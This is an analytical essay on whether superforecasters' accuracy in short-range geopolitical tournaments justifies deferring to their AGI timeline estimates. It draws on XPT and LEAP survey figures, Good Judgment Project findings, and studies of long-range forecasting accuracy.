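# Do superforecasters' geopolitical track records justify deferring to them on when AGI will arrive?

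## Superforecasters, their AGI dates, and what deferring to them means

Superforecasters are people who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments. Participants put probabilities on questions with a clear answer and a near deadline, such as whether a ceasefire will still hold in June, and the organisers score them once the answer is known. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited volunteers for a tournament held in the early 2010s by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. People now use the term a little more loosely. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which surveys experts and forecasters about AI, includes anyone who finished in the top 2% in a year of the IARPA tournament, as well as top performers on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website.

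Most of the tournament questions concerned politics and economics, but outsiders often treat superforecasters' dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people, as the neutral estimate. Company leaders have products to sell and AI researchers have careers in the field, while superforecasters have a scored record and, mostly, no stake. These advantages don't settle whether a record on ceasefires and elections should carry over to AGI.

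### How forecasts are scored

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

Suppose there are ten questions and seven of the events happen. Ana gives 70% to all ten, so her Brier score is (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21. She is perfectly calibrated, because 70% of the events she gave 70% happened. Ben gives 90% to the seven that happen and 10% to the three that do not, and scores 0.01. He is slightly worse calibrated than Ana, because his 90% events happened every time, but his forecasts are far more useful. Ana knew how often such events happen but not which ones would. Good calibration is therefore limited evidence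 of forecasting skill, while a good Brier score also requires some ability to distinguish the events that will happen from those that won't.

*AI forecasting in 2026* gives Brier scores from October 2025 on FRI's leaderboard, which compares people with AI models. Superforecasters scored 0.081, and GPT-4.5, a model now several generations old, scored 0.101. Comparing Brier scores across different sets of questions means little, since anyone does well on easy ones.

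### Three ways to use someone else's number

Deference means moving one's probability towards someone else's because of who they are, without checking their reasons. In practice, "trust the superforecasters" can mean at least three things, only some of which are pure deference.

Imagine an outsider who thinks AGI is 60% likely by 2050 and learns that superforecasters say 20%.

- The outsider can adopt the number and say 20%. This makes sense only if the outsider's own information, and everyone else's, adds nothing to what the superforecasters already took into account.
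- The outsider can give the number some weight. Equal weight leads to 40%, and a quarter of the weight leads to 50%. This needs much less: superforecasters only have to know or judge something that the outsider does not.
- The outsider can start at 20% and revise. Suppose the outsider then reads Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), in which Todd finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated the last 18 months of AI progress more than other groups did. That is a reason to go up from 20%, and how far depends on the outsider's own judgement of the evidence.

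The third approach relies least on the track record but requires the most from the outsider. Superforecasters often work this way themselves, starting from a base rate (how often an event has happened in similar past cases) and adjusting for the case at hand. A good argument for giving superforecasters some weight therefore isn't enough to justify adopting their number, although people who quote the number tend to treat it as if it were.

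### The forecasts at issue

There is no single superforecaster date for AGI. The main figures come from two Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) projects. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks answered the same questions over four months, and stopped updating on 31 October. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, written with FRI, collects the AGI forecasts and answers to a follow-up survey. The other project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey that began in 2025. Its eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results. The figures below are group medians, and the experts in the XPT rows are AI specialists only.

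| What had to happen | When people forecast it | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 2022 (XPT) | 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050, 74.8% by 2100 | 9% by 2030, 46% by 2050, 87% by 2100 |
| "Advanced AI" passes four tests | 2022 (XPT) | 2060 (90% interval 2035 to 2120) | 2046 (90% interval 2029 to 2100) |
| Cheap AI can fully substitute for human labour, or transforms the world comparably | November 2022 to February 2023 (XPT follow-up) | 13% by 2070 | 20% by 2070 |
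| Most LEAP panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists | April to May 2026 (LEAP) | 80%; if so, 2047 | 80%; if so, 2050 |

The contrast between 1% and 9% for 2030 is weaker than it looks, because only five AI specialists answered the Bostrom question, compared with about 30 superforecasters. When Hadshar pools all the XPT experts who answered, including specialists in nuclear and biological risk, the expert figure for 2030 drops to 3%. The gap for 2050 is more robust, since the pooled experts gave 45.5%, more than double the superforecasters' figure.

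"Advanced AI" is a more modest target than the name suggests. A single system has to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test (a judge tries hard to tell it from a human), answer questions well across many fields of expertise, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge within the equivalent of 100 hours of play. It doesn't have to be able to do anyone's job. Someone who quotes superforecasters as expecting "AGI in 2060" is citing their forecast for this question.

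The 13% figure comes from the follow-up survey and is hard to reconcile with superforecasters' other answers. Those who took the survey and had also answered the Bostrom question in the tournament had given Bostrom a 21% chance of affirming AGI by 2050. Full substitution for human labour is arguably a harder test, which could explain some of the difference. But answers within the survey were also inconsistent. About 26% of superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, yet about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that AGI would arise by the end of 2072. Their median chance of world output jumping by more than 15% in a year was 3.8% by 2070 but only 3% by 2100, although the longer period includes the shorter one. The experts were more inconsistent on that pair of questions, with medians of 16% and 10%. Survey respondents were not paid for accuracy and did not discuss their answers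 in teams, so the tournament figures deserve more trust. Still, an outsider who wants to defer to superforecasters has to choose which of their figures to adopt, and those figures vary greatly with the wording of the question.

LEAP's definition is much closer to what most people mean by AGI. A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote in FRI's post words the definition differently. It requires the system to outperform "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile, and it sets no cost limit. FRI ties the 80% figure to the fuller definition, so the two are best quoted together.

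FRI asked whether most panelists will agree that AGI exists, which gives the question a way to resolve but also makes it partly a forecast of other people's opinions. A panelist who expects AGI in 2045 but expects colleagues to agree only in 2050 should answer 2050. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes a related problem with an earlier LEAP question. FRI had asked what share of panelists would choose "rapid" as the description of AI progress in 2030, and its report then presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress. These are different quantities, since someone who is sure that 30% of panelists will choose "rapid" thinks a majority for "rapid" is impossible. FRI corrected the wording. The AGI question avoids that particular error because it asks for a probability, though still the probability that most panelists will agree AGI exists.

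In the 2026 LEAP figures, the superforecasters' conditional median was three years earlier than the experts', contrary to the common assumption that superforecasters give later dates. They did give later dates in 2022, by 14 years on the advanced AI question. In 2026 they also gave an earlier date, 2028 against the experts' 2030, for when AI will manage, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Their views had changed faster too. In the summer of 2025 and again in this wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to place AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technological importance. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Anyone who deferred to superforecasters in 2022 and has not checked since is deferring to a view that superforecasters as a group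 no longer hold.

Other well-regarded forecasters have given earlier dates. In January 2023, less than three months after the XPT closed, the forecasting group Samotsvety put 31% on AGI by 2030, according to a list of estimates compiled by Hadshar. Samotsvety defined AGI by a tough version of the Turing test, so its 31% and the XPT's 1% are for different events, but the difference in definition is unlikely to explain all of a thirtyfold gap. Sentinel, another forecasting team, has a median of 2039 for superintelligence, a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task, assuming no catastrophe and no deliberate slowdown. That is earlier than LEAP's date for AGI, even though superintelligence is a harder target. Specialists in AI forecasting give still earlier dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027,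 barring a substantial slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

### Reading a conditional median

In LEAP, the experts' median year of 2050 is conditional on the panel recognising AGI before 2100, which the experts gave only an 80% probability. The unconditional probability of AGI by a given year is the conditional probability multiplied by that 80%. The forecasts therefore imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, rather than the 50% suggested by "experts expect AGI by 2050".

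FRI's post has the quartiles for the experts. If AGI comes this century, they put 25% on its coming by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80%:

- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The plain probability therefore reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065. The midpoint is near 2057, seven years later than the headline date. The same calculation for superforecasters gives 40% by 2047, about twice the 20.5% that XPT superforecasters gave in 2022 for the slightly later year of 2050. Different people answered different questions, so the doubling only roughly indicates how far opinion moved.

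The multiplication is also approximate, because it combines group medians rather than one person's probabilities. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of AGI this century at 100%, 80% and 20%, and the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives this century, at 50%, 10% and 100%. The group medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the forecasters' own probabilities for 2050 are 50%, 8% and 20%, with a median of 20%. Real panels are unlikely to produce so large a gap, but calculating the exact figure would require the individual answers, so 2057 is best read as "the later 2050s".

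### The case for deferring, and four objections

The strongest case for deference is that an outsider cannot judge the technical arguments about AGI, and the people who can judge them disagree by decades. Superforecasters have shown, on questions whose answers are now known, that they weigh conflicting evidence better than most people. Nobody selected them for their opinions about AI, and they may be less prone to groupthink than specialists who share a field. In the XPT they also spent months on the questions, wrote out their reasons and argued with experts. An outsider has to start from some number, and superforecasters have better forecasting credentials than a company leader or the outsider.

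Four objections bear on how much of this survives.

Superforecasters earned their record on short-range questions, while AGI forecasts span decades. Hadshar notes that nobody has evaluated superforecasters over such a span. Forecasters who are more accurate in the short run also don't clearly share a view of the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the first 38 XPT questions to resolve with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero (*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*). Those estimates were of risk, not AGI dates, but deferring to superforecasters on AGI dates relies on the same inference from short-run accuracy to long-run credibility.

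No question about the arrival of AGI has resolved, either. The Bostrom question has its first deadline in 2030, and the result will do little to show whether to listen to the superforecasters or the AI specialists unless Bostrom has affirmed AGI by then. If he has not, the superforecasters' 1% will earn a Brier score of 0.0001 and the specialists' 9% will earn 0.0081, both excellent and hardly distinguishable. If he has, the scores will be about 0.98 and 0.83, both terrible.

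Because AGI is new, forecasts of it also depend mostly on the choice of reference class, the set of similar past cases used to calculate a base rate. One XPT team described its disagreement in these terms. Members who expected AI soon were projecting from the impressive models of the previous year or two, while those who expected it late were looking at some 75 years of AI research, full of optimistic predictions that had failed. Forecasters learn from tournaments to take such long histories seriously, which is good advice for most political questions but less clearly so for a technology without precedent.

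The last objection is that forecasting AGI may require knowledge of AI that superforecasters lack. XPT superforecasters and experts disagreed more about AI than about any other subject, so at least one group was missing something. One team of participants wrote that it might be wise to "defer somewhat" to people who had studied the matter at length, naming the AI analyst Ajeya Cotra, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the forecasting site Metaculus. An outsider who defers to superforecasters may therefore be deferring indirectly to Cotra, and one who averages superforecasters' forecasts with those of AI experts may be counting the experts twice.

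## What the geopolitical tournaments measured

The tournaments followed a discouraging study of political experts, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock published in 2005. Between 1987 and 2003 he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists on matters such as the stability of multi-ethnic states and the risk of war between countries. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014), the experts were overconfident and struggled to beat even simple statistical models. Kokotajlo (2019) goes further in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reporting that formal statistical models and a rule that extended the recent trend in each case both beat all the human forecasters.

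Tetlock called experts who explained most things through one big theory "hedgehogs", and those who drew on many small ideas and distrusted grand ones "foxes". The foxes were more accurate. Specialists had little advantage over the people he called "dilettantes". If style of thinking counted for more than specialist knowledge, it made sense to recruit good thinkers of any background and see how well they could forecast.

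The dilettantes, however, were people with doctorates forecasting outside their own area. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), by technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, reports this after one of its reviewers went back to the book. (The first two are forum usernames, and Arb is a research consultancy.) Undergraduates did far worse than either group. Participants also had little reason to try hard, since Tetlock had promised the experts anonymity and there were no public winners.

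### The IARPA tournament

IARPA's tournament ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities on the same questions. More than 25,000 people made well over a million predictions (Schoemaker and Tetlock, *Superforecasting*, 2016). The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won so clearly that IARPA stopped funding the other university teams after the second year (Luckbox, *The Superforecasters*).

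IARPA chose more than 500 questions over the four years, including whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria at the end of January 2012, whether North Korea would test a nuclear device within three months, and whether Moody's would downgrade Greek debt. In the first two years, questions stayed open for between 2 and 418 days, with an average of 102 or 109 days (the project's papers differ slightly). One superforecaster told Kokotajlo that the organisers picked questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%.

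*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the project. The researchers randomly assigned 2,246 volunteers to twelve conditions, which differed in the training people received and in whether they worked alone, in teams or in a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as the probability. At the end of the first year, the researchers put the five best performers from each condition, 60 people in all, into five elite teams of twelve. These were the first superforecasters, roughly the top 2%.

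The project used the original form of the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for every possible answer. On a yes-or-no question this is exactly double the simpler version, so always answering 50% scores 0.5 and the worst possible score is 2. The second-year averages, for questions open at least a month, were:

| Group in the second year | Forecasts made in the first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
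|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Working alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as untrained people working alone were in the last week. Some of their lead came from updating their forecasts more often. They averaged 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. But frequent updating can't explain a large gap in the first week, when nobody has had much time to update.

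In the table, superforecasters' error fell by nearly three quarters between the first week and the last, as news came in and the deadline approached. A superforecaster's AGI date from a survey a few years ago has not been updated in this way, so an outsider who adopts it gets the less accurate, early kind of forecast.

Forecasters were also well calibrated overall. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2016) found that they were overconfident by about 3% over three years, and by only 1% when they had training and worked in teams. They were less well calibrated when they claimed certainty. In the 2014 paper, events that participants called 100% likely early in a question's forecasting period happened only about 70% of the time.

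### Skill, luck and elite teams

*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters stayed accurate two years in a row, across hundreds of questions. Their scores did not slip back towards the average in the second year, as they should have if the first-year winners had merely been lucky. As a group, they met IARPA's fourth-year accuracy goals in the second year.

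This is slightly weaker evidence of individual skill than it sounds, because the researchers had also given the winners a flattering title and a team of equally keen colleagues. Some winners' individual performance may have declined while the new teams compensated for it. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how well the same people would have done without the label. Some superforecasters also lost their status each year. Kokotajlo reports, citing Tetlock's later book, that about 70% kept it from one year to the next.

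Ordinary participants provide a cleaner test because they received no special treatment. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) followed 743 people who had forecast in both years, excluding the elite teams. The researchers used only the first 25 questions to close to pick the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters, then compared the two groups on the remaining 174. The groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart for the rest of the two years. Luck could not have produced such a lasting gap.

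### What training, teams and aggregation added

Tetlock and colleagues estimate what each part of the project's method contributed:

- Recruiting and keeping better forecasters accounted for roughly 10% of the advantage over the other research teams.
- Training made people about 10% more accurate than those without it. The course took about 45 minutes and taught people to look for reference classes, average several estimates and watch for common biases. Its benefits lasted through the forecasting year.
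- Working in teams or prediction markets gave roughly another 10% over working alone.
- Better ways of combining forecasts added a further 35% over a plain average.

The biggest gain came from combining the crowd's forecasts statistically. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people who had a good record or put in more effort, averaged the forecasts on a scale of odds, and then usually pushed the result away from 50%. For example, if the average is 70%, or odds of 7 to 3, an exponent of 2 squares the odds to 49 to 9, which is 84%. The rationale is that each forecaster hedges because they have only part of the evidence, while the group has more.

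Pushing forecasts towards 0% or 100% is risky because a confident mistake greatly worsens the score. An expert told Kokotajlo that later data made the method's success in the tournament look like a fluke.

The published superforecaster figures for AGI are plain medians, with no such adjustment. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, both of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, write that these algorithms generally haven't improved superforecasters' accuracy by much, so a plain median probably loses little accuracy, at least on questions like the tournament's.

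### The public, simple models and experts

People who cite superforecasters' record often conflate three claims: that superforecasters beat the public, that they beat simple models, and that they beat experts. In a 2022 review, Arb was 99% confident in the first claim and 95% confident in the second, but found surprisingly few studies of the third.

The claim that superforecasters beat the public is the easiest to accept. Arb calls it almost trivial, because people who volunteer for forecasting tournaments follow the news more closely than most and care more about getting things right. If anything, the tournament understates the gap, because the "ordinary people" whom superforecasters outperformed were well educated. Entrants needed a bachelor's degree and had to sit about two hours of tests, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. Even the ordinary entrants averaged a score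 of 0.30, far better than the 0.53 they would have got by giving every possible answer equal probability.

A sensible rule of thumb can do much better than an even spread, though. In September 2011, for example, IARPA asked forecasters in the tournament whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea before the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as time passed. A simple formula would do the same. If the daily risk is constant and the chance of such a death over four months is 20%, the chance is about 11% with two months left and under 4% with twenty days left.

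One tournament question was decided twenty days before its deadline, when a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on it, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone, even though the teams had used the better method. Because a better method can score worse on any one question, the organisers needed hundreds of questions to tell good forecasters from bad ones, whereas the arrival of AGI is a single question.

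Arb's 95% still seems reasonable for rules of this sort, since superforecasters can start from the same base rate and add what they read in the news. AI systems are much stronger competitors than these rules. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that they have likely matched superforecasters on ForecastBench (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

The comparison with experts matters most for AGI, because outsiders usually have to choose between trusting superforecasters and trusting AI specialists. In the best study Arb found, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. Only one study, an unpublished extension of earlier work, used the fairest design, which compares a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. The forecasters had an advantage of about 3%. In the other studies, the experts had aims besides accuracy or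 were too few to make a good crowd.

Warren Hatch of Good Judgment replied under the review that most of the research it cited did not include superforecasters, and that combining superforecasters with experts gives the best results. His first point is a fair criticism of using the review to show that superforecasters are no better than experts, but it also leaves even less evidence that they are better.

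### How the 30% claim began

The most famous evidence that superforecasters beat experts concerns intelligence analysts. On 1 November 2013, the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius wrote that the Good Judgment Project's top forecasters had performed about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts and other secret material. In April 2014, National Public Radio reported that the project's predictions were often better than those of analysts with classified information. Campbell heard of the project through the NPR story and joined it, as described in *What I've Learned from the Good Judgment Project* (2015).

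The study people usually cite for the figure came later. Seth Goldstein, the IARPA official who managed the programme, and several co-authors compared the project's forecasts with those of a prediction market inside the US intelligence community, on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The project's best method had an average error of 0.15, compared with 0.23 for the analysts' market. Using the unrounded errors, that is 34.7% lower. Fewer than 20% of those questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared. Good Judgment suggests that he may have seen the previous year's results, but doesn't know.

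Superforecasters were only a small part of the winning side. The method applied the weighting and extremising described above to forecasts from the project's whole pool of survey forecasters, which included thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters. Good Judgment confirmed this after Arb's review prompted a debate, and corrected its website, which Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler concede had added to the confusion. They say the company has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst.

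The two sides also combined their forecasts differently. The analysts traded in a market, while the project averaged its volunteers' stated probabilities and adjusted the result. Goldstein's team found that the project's own prediction market did only about as well as the analysts' market. If volunteers and analysts do equally well when both use a market, much of the 34.7% difference probably comes from how the project combined its forecasts. Arb reaches this conclusion, with 85% confidence in its overall reading of the study, and adds that the plain average of the project's forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. Goldstein's team also chose the winning method after seeing the results, though several others came within 2% of it.

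The following year, Good Judgment ran a prediction market for superforecasters alone and found no statistically significant difference between that market and the adjusted pool on the same questions. Since the pool had beaten the analysts' market the year before, superforecasters would plausibly have beaten the analysts if both had used prediction markets. But this inference combines results from different years and questions, and the superforecasters' market and the pool may have differed by an amount the comparison didn't detect.

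Even if superforecasters had beaten the analysts directly, that would have been weak evidence of how they compare with experts on the subject of each question. Christian Ruhl, who had co-written a paper on forecasting for intelligence agencies, pointed out in a comment on Arb's review that analysts specialise while the tournament's questions ranged widely. An analyst of the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble. Analysts could choose their questions, so some will have kept to what they knew, but others may have treated the market as a game or a break from work. Nobody outside the agencies can tell how many analysts were in each group.

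Researchers also dispute how accurate the analysts' market was. Stastny and Lehner (2018) reported that it was more accurate than the agencies' written reports, which would make it a respectable benchmark. But the reports contained few numerical probabilities, so five other analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. Mandel (2019) objects to this comparison in *Too soon to tell*. The five readers had first made their own forecasts on the same questions, and the probabilities they then drew from the reports were about as accurate as those forecasts. The study may therefore have measured the readers' accuracy more than that of the reports.

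The part of the 30% claim that holds up is about crowds. Forecasts from a large pool of volunteers, when combined well, had about a third less error than those from a prediction market of professionals with access to secrets. That result is impressive and useful to anyone who runs an intelligence agency, but it doesn't show that a generalist with a good record knows better than a specialist in the field.

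### Forecasts of interest rates

Good Judgment's better evidence that its superforecasters can beat a strong professional rival now comes from economics. They give probabilities for what the US Federal Reserve will do to interest rates, which can be compared with the odds implied by futures prices, which reflect professional traders' bets. Good Judgment's *Monetary Policy Radar* quotes Joel Suss, a data journalist at the *Financial Times*, who found superforecasters more accurate than the market in 2023, in 2024 and in 2025 up to that point. According to Good Judgment's *Alternative data*, the newspaper's figures show that they were on average 30% more accurate than futures over 2024 and 2025.

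The *Financial Times* later added an AI forecasting system to the comparison, testing it on decisions from November 2024 onwards and taking care that it could not know the outcomes. According to Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, the AI only matched the market, and its written reasoning relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters were ahead of both. About a week before the September 2025 meeting, they put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s.

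Good Judgment sells forecasts and training, and these accounts are also advertising, so its choice of which results to publicise deserves some caution. But the newspaper made the underlying comparison, and beating professional traders for several years is hard to dismiss.

Its size is harder to judge. On the simpler Brier scale, a market at 92% for a cut that then happens scores 0.0064, and a forecaster at 100% scores 0. Both forecasts are excellent, and when most errors are this small, a 30% reduction may be a very small absolute difference. Had the Fed held rates, the market would have scored 0.85 and the forecaster 1. A few surprises can therefore decide such a comparison, and the Fed holds only eight scheduled meetings a year. Fortune (2026) reports that much of the advantage that traders on the prediction market Kalshi have in forecasting the Fed came from a single meeting, in September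 2024. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compares superforecasters with another prediction market, Polymarket, but covers only 25 meetings across four central banks.

Good Judgment attributes the lead to superforecasters not overreacting. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, futures prices swung towards a halt in the Fed's rate rises. Superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts because the Fed had given no sign of stopping, and they were right.

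The same steadiness hurts forecasts when the news marks a real change. Tetlock and colleagues report that forecasters in the tournament sometimes overreacted to news, but that underreacting was a bigger problem. For AGI, an outsider would need to know whether recent AI progress is more like the bank collapse or a real change of course, and the interest-rate record can't settle that.

### Subjects and horizons

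Forecasting skill was broad within world politics and economics. In the 2015 paper, Mellers and colleagues sorted the questions by region, format and how long they stayed open, and found that the same people tended to do well in each group. Someone who was accurate about the eurozone tended to be accurate about China, and a single underlying factor accounted for much of the variation in every case. Knowledge of politics still helped. Participants who scored better on tests of current affairs were more accurate, by about as much as those who scored better on intelligence tests. So the record supports transfer of skill from one part of world affairs to another, among people who already knew a good deal about the subject.

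In the first two years, tournament questions were open for about three and a half months on average and about fourteen months at most. Over all four years, superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than regular forecasters were 100 days ahead, according to the passage Kokotajlo quotes from Tetlock's book. In 2026, superforecasters' median date for AGI, if it comes this century, was 2047. That is about 21 years away, or some 70 times as long as the average tournament question was open. In Tetlock's earlier study, accuracy had already declined towards chance on forecasts five years ahead.

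Tournament forecasters also got regular feedback on their accuracy, which AGI forecasters lack. Each time a question closed, the project recalculated everyone's Brier score, so people found out within months whether they had been too bold or too timid. Mellers and colleagues compare them with weather forecasters and expert bridge players, who are well calibrated and also get clear, repeated feedback. If an election is four months away, superforecasters' record is a good reason to prefer their probability to one's own, and perhaps to adopt it. For AGI, the record is still evidence of good habits of judgement, but the tournament gave forecasters no practice on that subject or timescale.

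## Whether accuracy lasts over a decade or more

Tetlock has been pessimistic about forecasting beyond a few years. His 2015 book on superforecasters, written with the journalist Dan Gardner, argues that nobody has shown that political or economic forecasters can predict anything ten years ahead, apart from the obvious and the occasional lucky hit. In his earlier study, experts' accuracy fell towards chance five years ahead, though this doesn't necessarily mean they were guessing by then.

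Luke Muehlhauser reexamined Tetlock's figures in a review of long-range forecasting for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and found that accuracy had fallen by less than he assumed when he first heard of the decline. Tetlock had compared forecasts one or two years ahead with forecasts that mostly looked three to five years ahead. When he published in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due, so the study provides little evidence about accuracy beyond a decade.

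Data from the IARPA tournament hint at a more hopeful answer. Muehlhauser reproduces a chart from an unpublished Good Judgment Project report that shows how well forecasters judged which way questions would resolve. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did roughly no better than chance, while superforecasters did much better than chance and about as well as they did 125 days before the close. Muehlhauser notes that this would be consistent with accuracy declining fairly slowly over longer periods. But the 375-day result comes from the minority of questions that stayed open for over a year.

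### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

The best direct test covers 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997 as a sideline to his study of experts. The last of them came due in 2022.

Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with at least one test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for 40 possible border changes. These included secessions, such as a break-up of Canada or Sudan, and disputes between neighbours, such as Russia and Ukraine.

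Four of the 1988 participants and eleven of the 1997 participants specialized in nuclear weapons, and nine of the 1997 group specialized in border conflicts. The rest were well-educated generalists. None were superforecasters, since the tournament that first identified them began more than a decade later.

The researchers wanted questions of middling difficulty, harder than whether Iceland will build a nuclear weapon but easier than who will be US president in 25 years. They chose things that change slowly and for reasons that scholars partly understand, and required that between 5% and 25% of the cases changed over the full period. They admit that this gave the forecasters a reasonable chance of success.

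These are the average Brier scores, on the simpler scale where 1 is the worst possible:

| Question | Cases that changed | Always giving the base rate | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
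| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The base-rate rule has an unfair advantage because it uses the actual share of cases that changed, which nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997. Even so, the nuclear specialists' error at 25 years was half the rule's. On borders, specialists and generalists did equally well, and by 25 years both were only slightly better than the rule.

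The nuclear specialists did well mainly because they could tell the likely cases from the unlikely ones. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to those that did not, while the generalists gave 52% and 13%. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. This counts against the researchers' suspicion that specialists would exaggerate the dangers of their own subject and so look prescient whenever something went wrong.

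The nuclear result depends on only three events, the weapons tests by India and Pakistan in 1998 and by North Korea in 2006. India had already exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and the other two were known to be working on one. Tetlock and colleagues checked whether the specialists' lead was a fluke by rescoring the forecasts as if Iran had also built a bomb, and the lead grew slightly. They also acknowledge that participants spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of all answers were zero.

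### What bombs and borders suggest about AGI

The nuclear half of the study shows that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, and that specialists did so better than generalists. Tetlock and colleagues think the results for nuclear weapons and borders may differ because physicists and engineers understand the steps in building a bomb well, while nobody has a comparable theory of why borders move. If progress towards AGI also depends on technical steps that insiders can follow, AI specialists' dates deserve more weight than those of generalists.

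AGI is only partly comparable to nuclear proliferation. By 1988, people had known how to build a nuclear weapon for more than forty years, and forecasters had to judge which governments would want one and be able to get it. With AGI, researchers still disagree about what remains to be invented. The generalists who lost to the specialists also had no track record of accuracy, so superforecasters might have done better. The result is a reason to take specialist knowledge seriously in long-range forecasts, but it doesn't show that AI specialists will beat superforecasters.

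If AGI is more like a border change, an outsider loses nothing by preferring generalists to specialists, but also gains less by deferring to anybody. Forecasting error grew two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. When Tetlock and colleagues extended the trend, they found that at about 50 years, border forecasts would be no better than answering 50% every time. At 25 years, the forecasters' error was about 12% lower than that of the base-rate rule, and AGI has no agreed base rate to improve on.

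Both sets of questions also tested a somewhat different skill from the one needed to forecast AGI. A participant could score well by working out *which* countries were likely to change, whereas the AGI forecasts that people quote are about *when* a single event will happen. There is a little evidence of good timing. One participant wrote in 1997 that North Korea was five to ten years away from a nuclear weapon, and it tested one nine years later. But Tetlock and colleagues picked out this remark because it was prescient, and the scores don't measure timing separately from the choice of country.

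### Why older forecasts are little help

Muehlhauser tried to check many more long-range forecasts than these, and commissioned a new study of old ones, but concluded that there was little to learn from them.

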